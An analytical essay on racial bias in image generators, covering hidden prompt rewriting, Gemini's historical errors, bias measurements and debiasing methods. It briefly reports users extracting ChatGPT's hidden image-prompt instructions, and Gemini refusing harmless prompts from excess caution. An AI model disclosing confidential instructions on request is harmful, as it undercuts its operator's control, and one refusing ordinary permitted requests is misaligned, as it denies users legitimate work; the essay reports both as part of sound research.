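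Adding demographic words did change the pictures. Offert and Phan, severe critics of the method, write that a user would have seen a concrete improvement, and The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* also reports that results for people became more equal. How much the pictures changed is less clear. Offert and Phan cite Sasha Luccioni's 2023 study, in which 97% of DALL·E 2's images for prompts such as "CEO" and "director" showed people who looked white and male. OpenAI had named "CEO" as a prompt that the technique covered. If Luccioni's team made its pictures after July 2022, the technique often failed on prompts like these.

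### Asking for variety without naming a group

In the same year, researchers tried wording that named no group at all. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, introduced ENTIGEN, a set of 246 prompts with and without added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their skin color". They ran it on three early public generators. For each job, they compared the numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people:

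score = |light − dark| ÷ (light + dark)

A score of 0 means equal numbers of each skin colour, and 1 means everyone had the same skin colour. Human annotators judged the pictures of police officers and doctors. All three models scored 1 without the phrase. With it, minDALL·E scored 0.71, DALL·E-mini scored 0.67, and Stable Diffusion scored 0.5, a 75–25 split.

These results are less reliable than they look. The phrase "if honesty is the best policy", which has nothing to do with skin colour, lowered minDALL·E's score more than the relevant phrase did, to 0.6. Stable Diffusion often drew several people at once when given the longer prompts, and the annotators had to leave those pictures out. Its average number of good pictures per job fell from 8.5 to 3.5 when the prompt mentioned skin colour. Bansal and colleagues say they aren't recommending the method for practical use.

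They also couldn't explain why it worked when it did. They found a related phrase, "irrespective of their gender", only once in the captions they searched. Generators are trained on far more captions that use the word "Black" than captions that express a principle of equal treatment, so developers who want a predictable result have a reason to name the group.

### DALL·E 3 and the visible rewrite

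The rewriting became an open part of the product with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. ChatGPT was already expanding short requests into detailed ones, so it could add demographic words too. According to OpenAI's system card, the image model still tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young. After the same pattern appeared in early users' pictures, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's standing instructions so that its rewrites described more varied people.

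OpenAI also tested a second rewrite by another language model. The scores measure how well each combination matched OpenAI's own idea of good behaviour, and they are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Second rewrite | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The company released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Its gain of 3.2 points was about a fifth of the 16.3 points gained by the best version the company had found. The tests measured whether the right prompts gained words for race and gender when rewritten, and in what proportions, but did not examine the faces in the images.

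Rewriting prompts also caused errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to nonhuman things, and a word meant for one person could affect how the model drew another.

Offert and Phan tried the sign again in December 2023, asking ChatGPT for a lawyer holding a sign that spelled nothing. ChatGPT displayed its rewritten prompt, which described a "young East Asian male lawyer" with "a blank white sign". Baio's trick no longer worked, but users could now read the added demographic words in the displayed prompt.

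That same month, Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions. According to Popular AI, these were to specify gender and ancestry, and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". If so, within 18 months OpenAI had changed its target from reflecting the world's population to giving each ancestry an equal share. Leben and his co-author Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone by the following month.

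Also in January 2024, a developer complained that OpenAI's rewriter had added ethnicities to a prompt about a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewriter had described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether their ethnicity could stay unspecified. The prompt could have left it out, but the image model's default would then have determined which ethnicities the image showed.

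The default remained very white. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives racial shares for neutral prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". DALL·E 3 drew white people 90% of the time and Black people 0%, after rounding. For the new generator in GPT-4o, the figures were 67% and 19%. OpenAI doesn't say whether prompt revision contributed to the change, and it planned to make further improvements mainly through additional training.

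The averages hide big differences between prompts. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times. If DALL·E 3 had drawn white people 90% of the time for every prompt, about 88% of the prompts would have produced more than one race (1 − 0.9²⁰). Only 52% did, so for nearly half the prompts it drew the same race all 20 times. If GPT-4o had matched its average on every prompt, practically every prompt would have produced more than one race, but 85% did.

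### Gemini's false history

Google ran into the opposite problem in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people. The app gave users historical scenes with people who could not have been there, including "racially diverse Nazis", a phrase Offert and Phan quote from a headline. Google then stopped the app from generating any images of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people when someone asked for football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog"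 should get one.

Google's explanation mentions only "tuning", but Offert and Phan treat Gemini as another case of added words. Still, the mistake Google describes is the one that the first step of the procedure can easily cause. The system treated race as open because the prompt had no racial term, even though the historical setting had already settled it.

### How much accuracy the added words cost

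Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem on DALL·E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion. They couldn't test Gemini because of Google's pause. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, lists 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 of them for testing race. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to identify the races in each group. Two people checked a sample of 100 and found 92.5% of the racial labels correct.

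The researchers asked for the faces of each group's representative members, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier then sorted the faces into seven races. Accuracy is the share of the seven races that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The last column shows how many more races appear in the average picture than in the historical record.

| DALL·E 3 | Accuracy on race | Surplus races per picture |
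|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues' headline result is that the added phrases increased the surplus by 181.66% on average. That average combines race, where the surplus grew by about 57%, with gender, where it started small and roughly quadrupled.

The images also showed too many races before the researchers added demographic words to the prompt. This is probably due in part to classifier error, and some of it may come from OpenAI's API, which was already rewriting DALL·E 3 prompts.

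The phrases made the pictures more racially varied in 54.7% of the tests. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those tests, or about 35% of all tests, so greater variety did not always come with lower accuracy.

The last row of the table shows the results of a fix in which a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the event and adds instructions about who took part before the prompt reaches the image model. This raises accuracy above the level without any diversity phrase, so rewriting prompts doesn't have to produce false history. Only telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. It sometimes established that only men had taken part in an event and then described how to change that in the image.

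Looking up facts works when the prompt refers to real people whose demographics are known. It would have kept Google's image generator from depicting Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color. It doesn't help with a prompt like "a person", which refers to no one in particular and so leaves no race to look up.

OpenAI has its own test, which uses prompts about people whose demographic attributes are known, such as "the founding fathers". In 2025 it reported that the images showed people with the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. These scores are much higher than Wan and colleagues' because OpenAI chose prompts where everyone should have the same attributes, while many groups in DoFaiR were mixed.

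### Keeping count

Drawing terms at random gives the right mix only on average. If a program makes 50 pictures and draws from nine races with equal probability, each race should appear about 5.6 times, but some could easily appear twice and others ten times. Language models are worse than a random draw because they choose some terms more often than others.

In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by counting. They considered a newspaper editor who has to use a commercial generator and can't retrain it. First they had ChatGPT write 200 headlines about career success that mentioned no names, races or genders, and asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate them. All but three of the pictures showed men, and about 90% of the men were white, the same share OpenAI later published for its own prompts.

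DebiasPI gives the generator a headline, a list of races and the number of pictures wanted for each. The generator picks a race and draws the person. It then reports the race it picked, or a separate classifier labels the picture. DebiasPI subtracts one from the number still wanted for that race, and when that number reaches zero, it instructs the generator to stop using that race. With nine races and 50 pictures, each race came up five or six times.

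When the prompt included the list but no target or counter, DALL·E 3 drew ten Black people, five white people and one Pacific Islander. The list alone had reduced the white share from about 90% to about 31%.

But the skin tones still clustered in medium brown when the nine races were balanced. When Bonna and colleagues asked for mostly light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced the four palest tones on Monk's ten-tone scale. Both findings come from runs of about 50 pictures.

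A more disturbing result came from an earlier run of 200 pictures, in which the prompts listed races but the program kept no count. DALL·E 3 often split the picture in two, showing a person before success on one side and after it on the other. In 14 of these pairs the two people had different skin tones, and in all 14 the successful one was lighter. Listing races had changed who could appear but hadn't broken the link between light skin and success. Keeping a count wouldn't break it either, because a count only tracks how often each race appears.

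### Did OpenAI fix the user?

Offert and Phan mainly object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They use the writer Eryk Salvaggio's term "shadow prompting" for the hidden words. They argue that whiteness is so durable in these models that only something this blunt can interrupt it, and that the company intervened mainly to protect its business. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar criticism in New Scientist in 2022, calling the change "a sticking plaster".

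Later evidence from DALL·E 3 supports them. Bonna and colleagues and OpenAI both found that about 90% of the people in their pictures were white. If ChatGPT's rule about equal probabilities disappeared in January 2024, they probably made most or all of those pictures without it. A share that high is what one would expect if the rule had never changed the model itself. However, neither group measured the white share while the rule was in force, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

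Offert and Phan accept that adding demographic words did give users more varied pictures. People who see a poster in a clinic see the patient on it, not the model's weights. A company can also correct a written rule in an afternoon, without retraining the model, and a user who reads "young East Asian male lawyer" in the revised prompt can object to it. Users could do this only once OpenAI began showing its rewrites. In 2022 it kept them hidden, which Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticised at the time.

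The charge is about the image model and the reply is about the product, so both can be right. Which matters more depends on whether the rule applies to every request and how long the company keeps it.

Offert and Phan also call Gemini's failure an "undercorrection", not an overcorrection as it is commonly described, because the pictures depict a world where nobody would have needed to add demographic words to prompts. A racially mixed Nazi unit leaves out the exclusion that Nazism was built on. This argument is persuasive for historical scenes but doesn't apply to most requests, since a picture of a Black firefighter today doesn't imply that fire services have always hired fairly.

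Their complaint about language is partly out of date. With DALL·E 2's documentation in mind, they write that companies say "bias" when "whiteness is too uncomfortable to say". A year later, OpenAI stated plainly that DALL·E 3 favoured people who looked white.

Users also object that rewriting their prompts takes control away from them. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatically revising their prompts reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. This was the effect of rewriting in general, and demographic words may have contributed little to it.

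### ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026

OpenAI no longer publishes the racial breakdown of people in generated images with each new generator. Neither the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the September card for version 2.5 has a section on demographic bias or mentions adding diversity terms to prompts. Both focus on deepfakes, violence, biological weapons and other misuse.

Google's documentation is no more specific about race. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists data filtering, fine-tuning, human feedback and safety filters among its precautions, but not prompt revision, and gives no percentages by race. Google DeepMind says it evaluates another model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, for "representation". In November 2026 Google moved its Pics app to a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the improvements as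 more realistic images, more precise edits and cleaner text.

ChatGPT's pictures suggest that it wasn't adding many racial terms to prompts in early 2026. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* describes an April test of 11 roles, with no demographic words in the prompts. The doctor and the CEO came out as white men and the nurse as a white woman. If ChatGPT had still been choosing among, say, five ancestries with equal probability, all three would have been white less than 1% of the time. Three pictures from one person's test are weak evidence, but they agree with Balestri's results from OpenAI's API in January.

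A larger test would be easy to run. According to Popular AI, one of OpenAI's APIs still revises image prompts automatically and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". A developer could send the prompt "a person" a few hundred times and count how many revised prompts name a race.

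## Whether naming other groups keeps whiteness unmarked

The same count would show whether the software ever adds the word "white". If it adds a word to get a Black or Asian person and nothing to get a white one, users will see a wider range of people, but the software will still leave whiteness unmarked, the practice Dyer wanted to end.

One can turn this into a general argument against adding demographic words:

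1. The unmarked category is the one that needs no word.
2. Rewriting prompts produces people who aren't white by adding a word.
3. The same prompt without that word still produces white people.

So the rule "white unless stated" seems to still apply, and the fix seems to rely on it. English has a similar rule for lions. If a zoo puts "lioness" on more of its signs, visitors will read about more females, but "lion" on the other signs will still suggest a male.

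Offert and Phan come close to this argument, since they think added keywords only interrupt a whiteness that persists in the model. But they allow that the method may have unsettled the idea of an unmarked human, because the hidden keywords appeared on signs that were supposed to be blank.

### Needing no word

Saying that a group needs no word can mean that people don't bother to name it, or that they get that group without naming it. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) offers some evidence of the first among human writers. Crowdworkers wrote stories about people who create or fall in love with an artificial human, then answered questions about their characters' race. They said the artificial human was white in 62.4% of the stories and had no race in 22%, and that the creator or lover was white in 75.2%. The researchers learned this only by asking. One writer commented, "Didn't imagine any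 race. Race is unimportant." The answers don't show whether the others had pictured a white person while writing or chose one when the form required it.

One can measure the second meaning in an image generator without asking people what they pictured. If a group's share of the pictures is s, a user who doesn't name the group will need 1 ÷ s pictures on average to get one that shows it. If DALL·E 3's averages on OpenAI's neutral prompts (90% white, 0% Black) had held for every prompt, a user would have needed about 1.1 pictures to get a white person and would hardly ever have got a Black person without asking. On the same assumption, GPT-4o's averages (67% white, 19% Black) give 1.5 pictures for a white person and 5.3 for a Black person.

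So how often the third step of the argument is true depends on the generator. It was almost always true of GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026, when about 97% of the people it drew were white. It would be false of a generator that drew every group equally often. Adding words to prompts can't produce such a generator, because it doesn't change the image model.

### Is "white" on the list?

One objection to the second step is that the software can also add "white". None of the signs that exposed DALL·E 2's hidden words included the word "white", but there is better evidence about DALL·E 3.

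In October 2023, users got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions it followed when writing prompts for DALL·E 3. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced them in *Now add a walrus* (2023) and described the passage on diversity as a way around biases "baked into" the image model. The passage instructed ChatGPT to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* gives the same rule. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the text, but ChatGPT gave identical wording to different accounts, so it probably hadn't invented it.

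These versions don't list any ancestries, but an instruction to describe each person applies to white people too. A later version does list some. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, it gave "Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian, White" as examples and asked for equal probabilities. The list includes white people twice, as "Caucasian" and "White", and omits East Asians. If ChatGPT had picked from the six at random, about a third of the people would have been white.

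ChatGPT's instructions aren't enough evidence on their own, since a language model may not follow them, but the rewritten prompts also name white people. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family" in January 2025, the rewrite described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that rewriting introduced words including "Caucasian", "African" and "Hispanic".

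Google's Imagen 4 handled "a couple" differently. Its rewriter specified a man with short, dark hair in a light blue linen shirt, a woman with long brown hair in a white sundress, and a beach at sunset, but left the race of both people to the image model.

Whether the invented firefighter generator names whiteness depends on the list of words its rewriter adds. In the version described earlier, the rewriter adds "Black", "Asian" and "Indian" to 25 of 100 requests each and leaves the other 25 unchanged. It could instead add "white" to those 25.

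| | No rewriting | List without "white" | List with "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White firefighters per 100 | 80 | 20 | 25 |
| White firefighters whose prompt names their race | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other firefighters whose prompt names their race | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| White share where the prompt names no race | 80% | 80% | No such prompts |

Before any rewriting, none of the prompts names a race. Rewriting them with the list that omits "white" cuts the white share of the pictures from 80% to 20%, but it also makes white the unmarked category in the prompts. This version fits the argument well, because it produces white firefighters by adding no race to the prompt and relying on the model's default.

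The list with "white" doesn't rely on the default, since it would give the same result if the image model drew only Asian people for a bare prompt. Only the list without "white" relies on it, although the default is the reason for having a fix in both cases.

The difference could matter again if a developer trained a new model on these pictures, with the rewritten prompts as captions. White people appear in only 20% of the pictures made with the first list, but in 80% of the ones whose captions name no race. A model that learned these pairs perfectly would draw white firefighters 80% of the time for "a firefighter", as the old one did. The second list would give the new model no examples of a bare prompt.

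### Ahmed on declaring whiteness

Putting "white" on the list names it, but the model will still draw white people when nobody asks for them. The theorist Sara Ahmed makes a related point about people and institutions that declare their whiteness or their racism. She starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative, an utterance that does something by being said, such as "I name this ship". A performative works only in the right conditions, so a passer-by who says those words doesn't name the ship.

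According to Lockard (2016), in *Unhappy Confessions*, Ahmed's 2004 essay argues that a white person who says "I am racist" is usually trying to do something about racism by saying it. But if people think real racists don't know that they are racist, the admission also suggests that the speaker isn't one. The speaker feels relief without committing to anything. Lockard agrees, but she thinks Ahmed misuses Austin's terms. Ahmed calls these statements "non-performative", which in Austin's scheme would make them plain descriptions like "it is raining". Lockard sees them as failed attempts to act, which Austin called "unhappy" performatives.

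*The Nonperformativity of Antiracism* (Ahmed, 2006) applies the idea to British universities, which had to write race-equality policies under a law passed in 2000. Ahmed interviewed diversity staff at ten universities and had helped write a policy herself, which her team used to record inequality and racism at their own university. An official body praised the document, and the vice-chancellor congratulated the staff on doing well. Having a good policy had come to mean being good at race equality. Ahmed concludes that such statements "'work' precisely by not bringing about the effects that they name".

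The word "Caucasian" in a rewritten prompt does what its author wants, since the image model draws a white person, so it isn't a statement of this kind. But when Dyer wrote of making whiteness strange, he wanted white people to notice that they belong to a race, and they can't notice a word that only the image model receives. Naming whiteness in the prompt therefore equalises the naming rates but does little for Dyer's purpose.

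OpenAI's 2023 admission that DALL·E 3 tended to generate people who looked white is closer to Ahmed's examples, because a reader could easily take it as evidence that the company had the problem under control.

Ahmed recommends finding out what a document does by following how people use it, because she doesn't think reading it can settle the question. By that test, OpenAI's admission has a mixed record. Two years later the company published the figures that showed a drop in the white share, and it planned further training. So the admission doesn't seem to have served as a substitute for change, although it may not have caused the drop. But the cards for OpenAI's 2026 generators have no section on demographic bias, so outsiders can no longer use them to check for it.

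### What three rewriters treat as unmarked

All of this assumes that the rewriter adds only a word for race. Urman and colleagues (September 2026) examined everything that rewriters add, and asked for which countries rewriters add the least.

The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 prompts in each of 14 areas of life. They then made versions that named a place and were written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. The English prompts and their versions for 31 pairings of language and place made 8,960 prompts in total (280 + 280 × 31). The researchers sent them all to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, whose APIs returned the rewritten prompts.

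Their contextual markedness score compares the rewrite of a prompt that names a place with the rewrite of the same prompt without one. A language model turns each rewrite into an embedding, and the score depends on the angle between the two:

markedness = 1 − cos(rewrite without a place, rewrite with a place)

The score is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it rises as the rewrites differ more in meaning. The researchers averaged it over all the prompts for each place.

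When a prompt names no country, the rewriter describes something closer to the United States than to anywhere else in the study. The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The length of the rewrites explained almost none of the variation.

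A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. So the researchers also measured whether a rewriter reduces a place to a few stock details. They collected the words that each system inserted and looked for those it used often for one place but seldom for others. The flattening score has two parts:

flattening = ½ × (prevalence + spread)

Prevalence is the share of a place's inserted vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. Spread is the share of the place's prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words.

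Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. Their distinctive words made up 15–22% of the vocabulary but appeared in 77–96% of the prompts, so even Finnish scenes about politics and advertising included snow. Saudi scenes had deserts and palms, and Mexican scenes had sombreros and cactuses. When the researchers asked DALL·E 3 for a person doing sports in Egypt, the rewritten prompt described "an individual of Egyptian descent" running beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. The United States scored among the lowest, along with Germany and Romania.

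This is good evidence that rewriters have an unmarked category, but the category is a country. The study has no scores for racial groups, and its results don't follow race. Finland, which is overwhelmingly white and much whiter than the United States, was among the most marked places, so being white clearly isn't enough to go unmarked. The unmarked category seems to be American, or at least Anglophone, and the evidence that it is also white has to come from other sources, such as counts of faces and the tests of CLIP.

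Even the national result is hard to interpret, because some of Finland's score may reflect the language of the prompts. The Finnish prompts were in Finnish or Swedish, while those without a place were in English, as were those for the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Australia. Comparing only those four countries would avoid the problem.

Some of the distinctive words concern ethnicity. DALL·E 3's top ten for China included six ethnic groups, among them Han and Uighur. For the United States, GPT Image 1.5's list included "ethnicity" and Imagen 4's included "Hispanic". No country's list included "White" or "Caucasian". Their absence fits the argument that whiteness goes unmarked but doesn't establish it, because the method can't detect words that a rewriter uses for every country, and DALL·E 3 may have used "Caucasian" that way.

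### Viewers see pictures

Another objection is that someone looking at a poster sees a Black firefighter but not the word in the prompt that led the generator to depict her. An imbalance in that hidden text might then interest only linguists.

Urman and colleagues report that users can see revised prompts through the APIs but not on the companies' websites. The researchers had also wanted to test xAI's generator, but around March 2026 the company began leaving the revised prompt field empty.

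But hidden words can affect more of the picture than the person's race. Urman and colleagues tested this with prompts that GPT Image 1.5's rewriter had revised. They gave the original and revised versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept every other setting the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures had to come from the rewriting. A vision-language model then described the pictures. The main test used English prompts and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

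Rewriting the prompts made the pictures more stereotyped. With Flux, the words "Union Jack" appeared in the descriptions of about 12% of the British pictures from original prompts and 40% of those from revised ones. With SDXL, the figure rose from about 2% to 18%. Deserts appeared in 14% of Flux's Australian pictures after rewriting and in none before. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even without rewriting.

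The American pictures changed too. On Flux, rewriting moved them away from the pictures with no named country more than it moved any of the others, and suburbs became more common. But they were still the closest of the four to those pictures, and their flattening score hardly rose. America had distinctive details, but the rewriter didn't keep inserting the same few.

If "Black" or "Asian" adds extra details in the same way, viewers will see the effects of the marking even if they never see the word. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* found that rewriting often added "traditional" to prompts about some activities, which suggests how this might happen, but that study also concerns nationality. Urman and colleagues say their method would work for other social categories. One could compare the rewrites and pictures for "a Black firefighter",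 "a white firefighter" and "a firefighter", and check whether the white firefighter is closest to the one with no stated race. Until someone does, the reply to this objection relies on an analogy between nationality and race.

### The violinist nobody described

Naming one person's race in a prompt can also affect how the other people in the picture look. In an example from the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI prompted for a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar and specified only the man's race. The violinist looked Asian when the man was described as "Asian", but she did not look African when he was described as "African".

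OpenAI shows only a row of pictures for each word and doesn't explain the difference. Asian women may appear with violins more often than African women do in the training pictures, or the model may have learned to put Asian people together. Either way, adding one word may not be enough, since "African" changed the guitarist but the model drew the violinist as it otherwise would.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Federico Bianchi's team had reported something similar with disability. When they asked an earlier DALL·E for a woman in a room full of people, nobody in the crowd had a visible disability. When they asked for a disabled woman in the same setting, several people were in wheelchairs. The first crowd had seemed neutral, but describing one woman as disabled also changed how the people around her were depicted.

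ChatGPT's instruction to describe each person would have covered the violinist, but it isn't practical for an audience of forty. The October 2023 instructions allowed ChatGPT to call a group of more than three people "diverse". The version with the list of ancestries banned that word, so the image model would have chosen the audience's race. *A Phenomenology of Whiteness* (Ahmed, 2010) describes whiteness as a habit that becomes the background to what people do, while others stand out when they arrive. Ahmed was writing about living in a white world in a body that isn't white, but her description would also fit a picture of a Black guitarist playing to an audience that the image model has made white by default.

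That picture may be less likely now. GPT Image 2 usually varies the skin tones in groups of software engineers even when the prompt has no racial words. But the engineers are the subjects of those images, and nobody seems to have counted the faces in the background.

### A rule that no user meets

The last objection is that the default does no harm even if it remains in the model. Suppose the software never stops running, catches every request, and names everyone's race, including that of white people and the audience. The image model would then never receive the bare prompt. "White unless stated" would only describe how the model would respond if it did, and couldn't shape anybody's idea of what a person looks like.

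For a product like that, the objection seems right. Dyer's complaint was about what people see and say, and people can't see a tendency that never shows up in a picture. Someone might still want to know about the tendency, but it would do no harm while the correction held.

No product has been shown to meet those conditions, and people do come across the default. A business that builds on an API may send prompts that nobody revises, or that a rewriter expands without mentioning race, as Imagen 4's rewriter did with "a couple". Someone who downloads an open model can send it any prompt. In the forum thread about ethnicity, one user wrote that Midjourney, a rival generator, always drew white people when the prompt didn't specify an ethnicity: "As a white person, I don't always notice, but my POC colleagues always do."

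The correction can also be removed. The instruction to use all ancestries with equal probability wasn't in the version that Willison published in late October 2023, and it was gone by January 2024, so it may have lasted less than three months. ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything differently to start seeing the default again.

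## Reweighting training data and altering the model

Adding words to prompts does not change the image model's default. If a developer instead changes who the model draws for "a firefighter", the change also applies when people use the model through an API or download it.

### Restoring the mix that a filter disturbed

OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's training pictures to offset the effects of its own filtering, not to make groups equal. It had first removed violent and sexual pictures, using classifiers set to catch as many as possible even if they also removed harmless ones. These filters removed about 5% of the collection, and disproportionately removed pictures of women. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man". A test model trained on the filtered pictures drew almost only men for "a ceo", while one trained on the full collection favoured men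 less strongly. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might themselves be biased.

The company then trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the full and the filtered collections, to estimate which of the two a picture came from. That estimate gives each picture a weight:

weight = P(full collection | picture) ÷ P(filtered collection | picture)

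An estimate of 0.8 gives a weight of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Training multiplies the model's error on the picture by this weight, which has the same effect as repeating the picture that many times. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a collection that is half cats and half dogs. Dogs are a third of what remains. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.75, which restores the even mix.

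After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI gave no figures for words about race.

Even a perfect result would only restore the mix from before the filtering, so a collection that had been 60% white would be 60% white again. OpenAI described bias in the original data as a difficult problem that it was still studying. A developer who wanted a different mix could weight each group's pictures by the group's desired share divided by its current share. Going from 60% white to 50%, for example, would give each picture of a white person a weight of 0.83 and each picture of anyone else a weight of 1.25. This would require a racial label for every picture, which OpenAI's method didn't.

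### Equal pictures, unequal captions

In the invented set of 100 captioned pictures, 60 people are white, and the captions name race for 2% of the white people and 40% of the others. The same formula gives the effect of changing the pictures, the captions or both.

| | White share of pictures | Naming rate, white | Naming rate, everyone else | White share where captions don't name race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
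| Original | 60% | 2% | 40% | 71% |
| Equal numbers of pictures | 50% | 2% | 40% | 62% |
| Fewer white people | 38% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal naming rates | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Equal numbers and naming rates | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Even when the training data has equal numbers of pictures of each group, white people make up 62% of those whose race the captions don't name. If guidance raised each group's share to the fourth power, as in the earlier illustration, the generator would draw a white person for about 88% of prompts that don't name a race.

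Cutting the white share of the pictures to 38% produces an even split between white people and everyone else among pictures whose captions don't mention race. Reducing white people to a quarter of that group would require cutting their share of all the pictures to 17%. Even with an even split, white would remain the unmarked category, because the captions would still mention race for 2% of white people and 40% of the others. Anyone counting only faces would miss this and consider the problem solved. The cut also makes the captions more lopsided. For every caption that mentions a white person's race, about 33 mention another race, up from about 13 originally.

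A developer could remove that asymmetry by telling the captioning model to state race in a random fifth of captions, whatever the person's race. The generator would then learn from captions that name each race as well as from captions that name none. If 60% of the pictures show white people, this would still leave a white majority, so the developer would also need to weight the pictures. The captioning model would also have to guess the race of real people, often without a usable cue.

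Balanced data might not produce balanced pictures. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared the gender mix in 1.8 million web pictures of about 150 jobs with the mix in Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same jobs. The generator exaggerated the imbalance for 56% of the jobs and reduced it for 22%. Women and men were almost equally common in the training pictures of teachers, but not in the generated ones. This may be because the generator's text encoder, CLIP, had learned from a different set of pictures.

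### Steering without new weights

The remedy that Friedrich and colleagues propose acts while the picture forms. Ordinary guidance compares the network's noise estimate with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference by a factor s. Fair Diffusion adds a further term, γ:

estimate = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)] + γ(demographic terms)

A lookup table lists the prompts that need correcting, such as "firefighter". For each picture, the software randomly picks a direction, such as towards "female person" and away from "male person", and γ shifts every step in that direction. The rest of the picture stays much the same. Across the 150 jobs, the typical share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%.

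The study offers only sample pictures for race. Stable Diffusion usually drew white-looking women for "A photo of a woman", and the researchers steered it towards "Asian", "Indian", "African", "European", "Middle Eastern" and "Latino (Hispanic)". The list includes "European", so it names white people too. But the steering is still a way of adding demographic words, by a different route, and the model returns to its default when someone switches the steering off.

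Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, change the prompt's embedding instead:

1. Encode a small set of prompts that name groups, such as "a Black man riding a bike".
2. Use each group's embeddings to find the directions in which the groups differ.
3. Find a set of directions, P, that keeps most of the variation among the prompts but little of the difference between groups.
4. Replace each new prompt's embedding E with its projection, PPᵀE.
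5. Push the result a random distance along a direction associated with one group.

The third step minimises −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖². The first term falls as P keeps more of the overall variation, Σ. The second term rises with the group differences, B, that remain, and λ sets its weight.

The projection is unlikely to equalise the groups by itself, because "a firefighter" contains no racial word to remove and the image network would still have to give the firefighter a face. Much of the effect seems to come from the random push. In a test on gender, fairness was 0.455 when the push followed real differences between groups and 0.167 when its direction was random. So FairImagen also moves each picture towards some group, but it uses numbers instead of words.

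Fu and colleagues tested race on 100 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3. Their fairness score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears:

fairness = 1 − (sum of |share − 1/k|) ÷ (2 × (1 − 1/k)), where k is the number of groups

FairImagen raised the score from 0.193 to 0.389. If white people were the only group with more than a fifth of the pictures, their share would have fallen from about 85% to 69%. The researchers took the best achievable result to be the score from adding each group's name to the prompt equally often, which was only 0.444. FairImagen closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the original score and that one. Either the generator didn't always follow the added words or DeepFace, which labelled the faces, often got them wrong.

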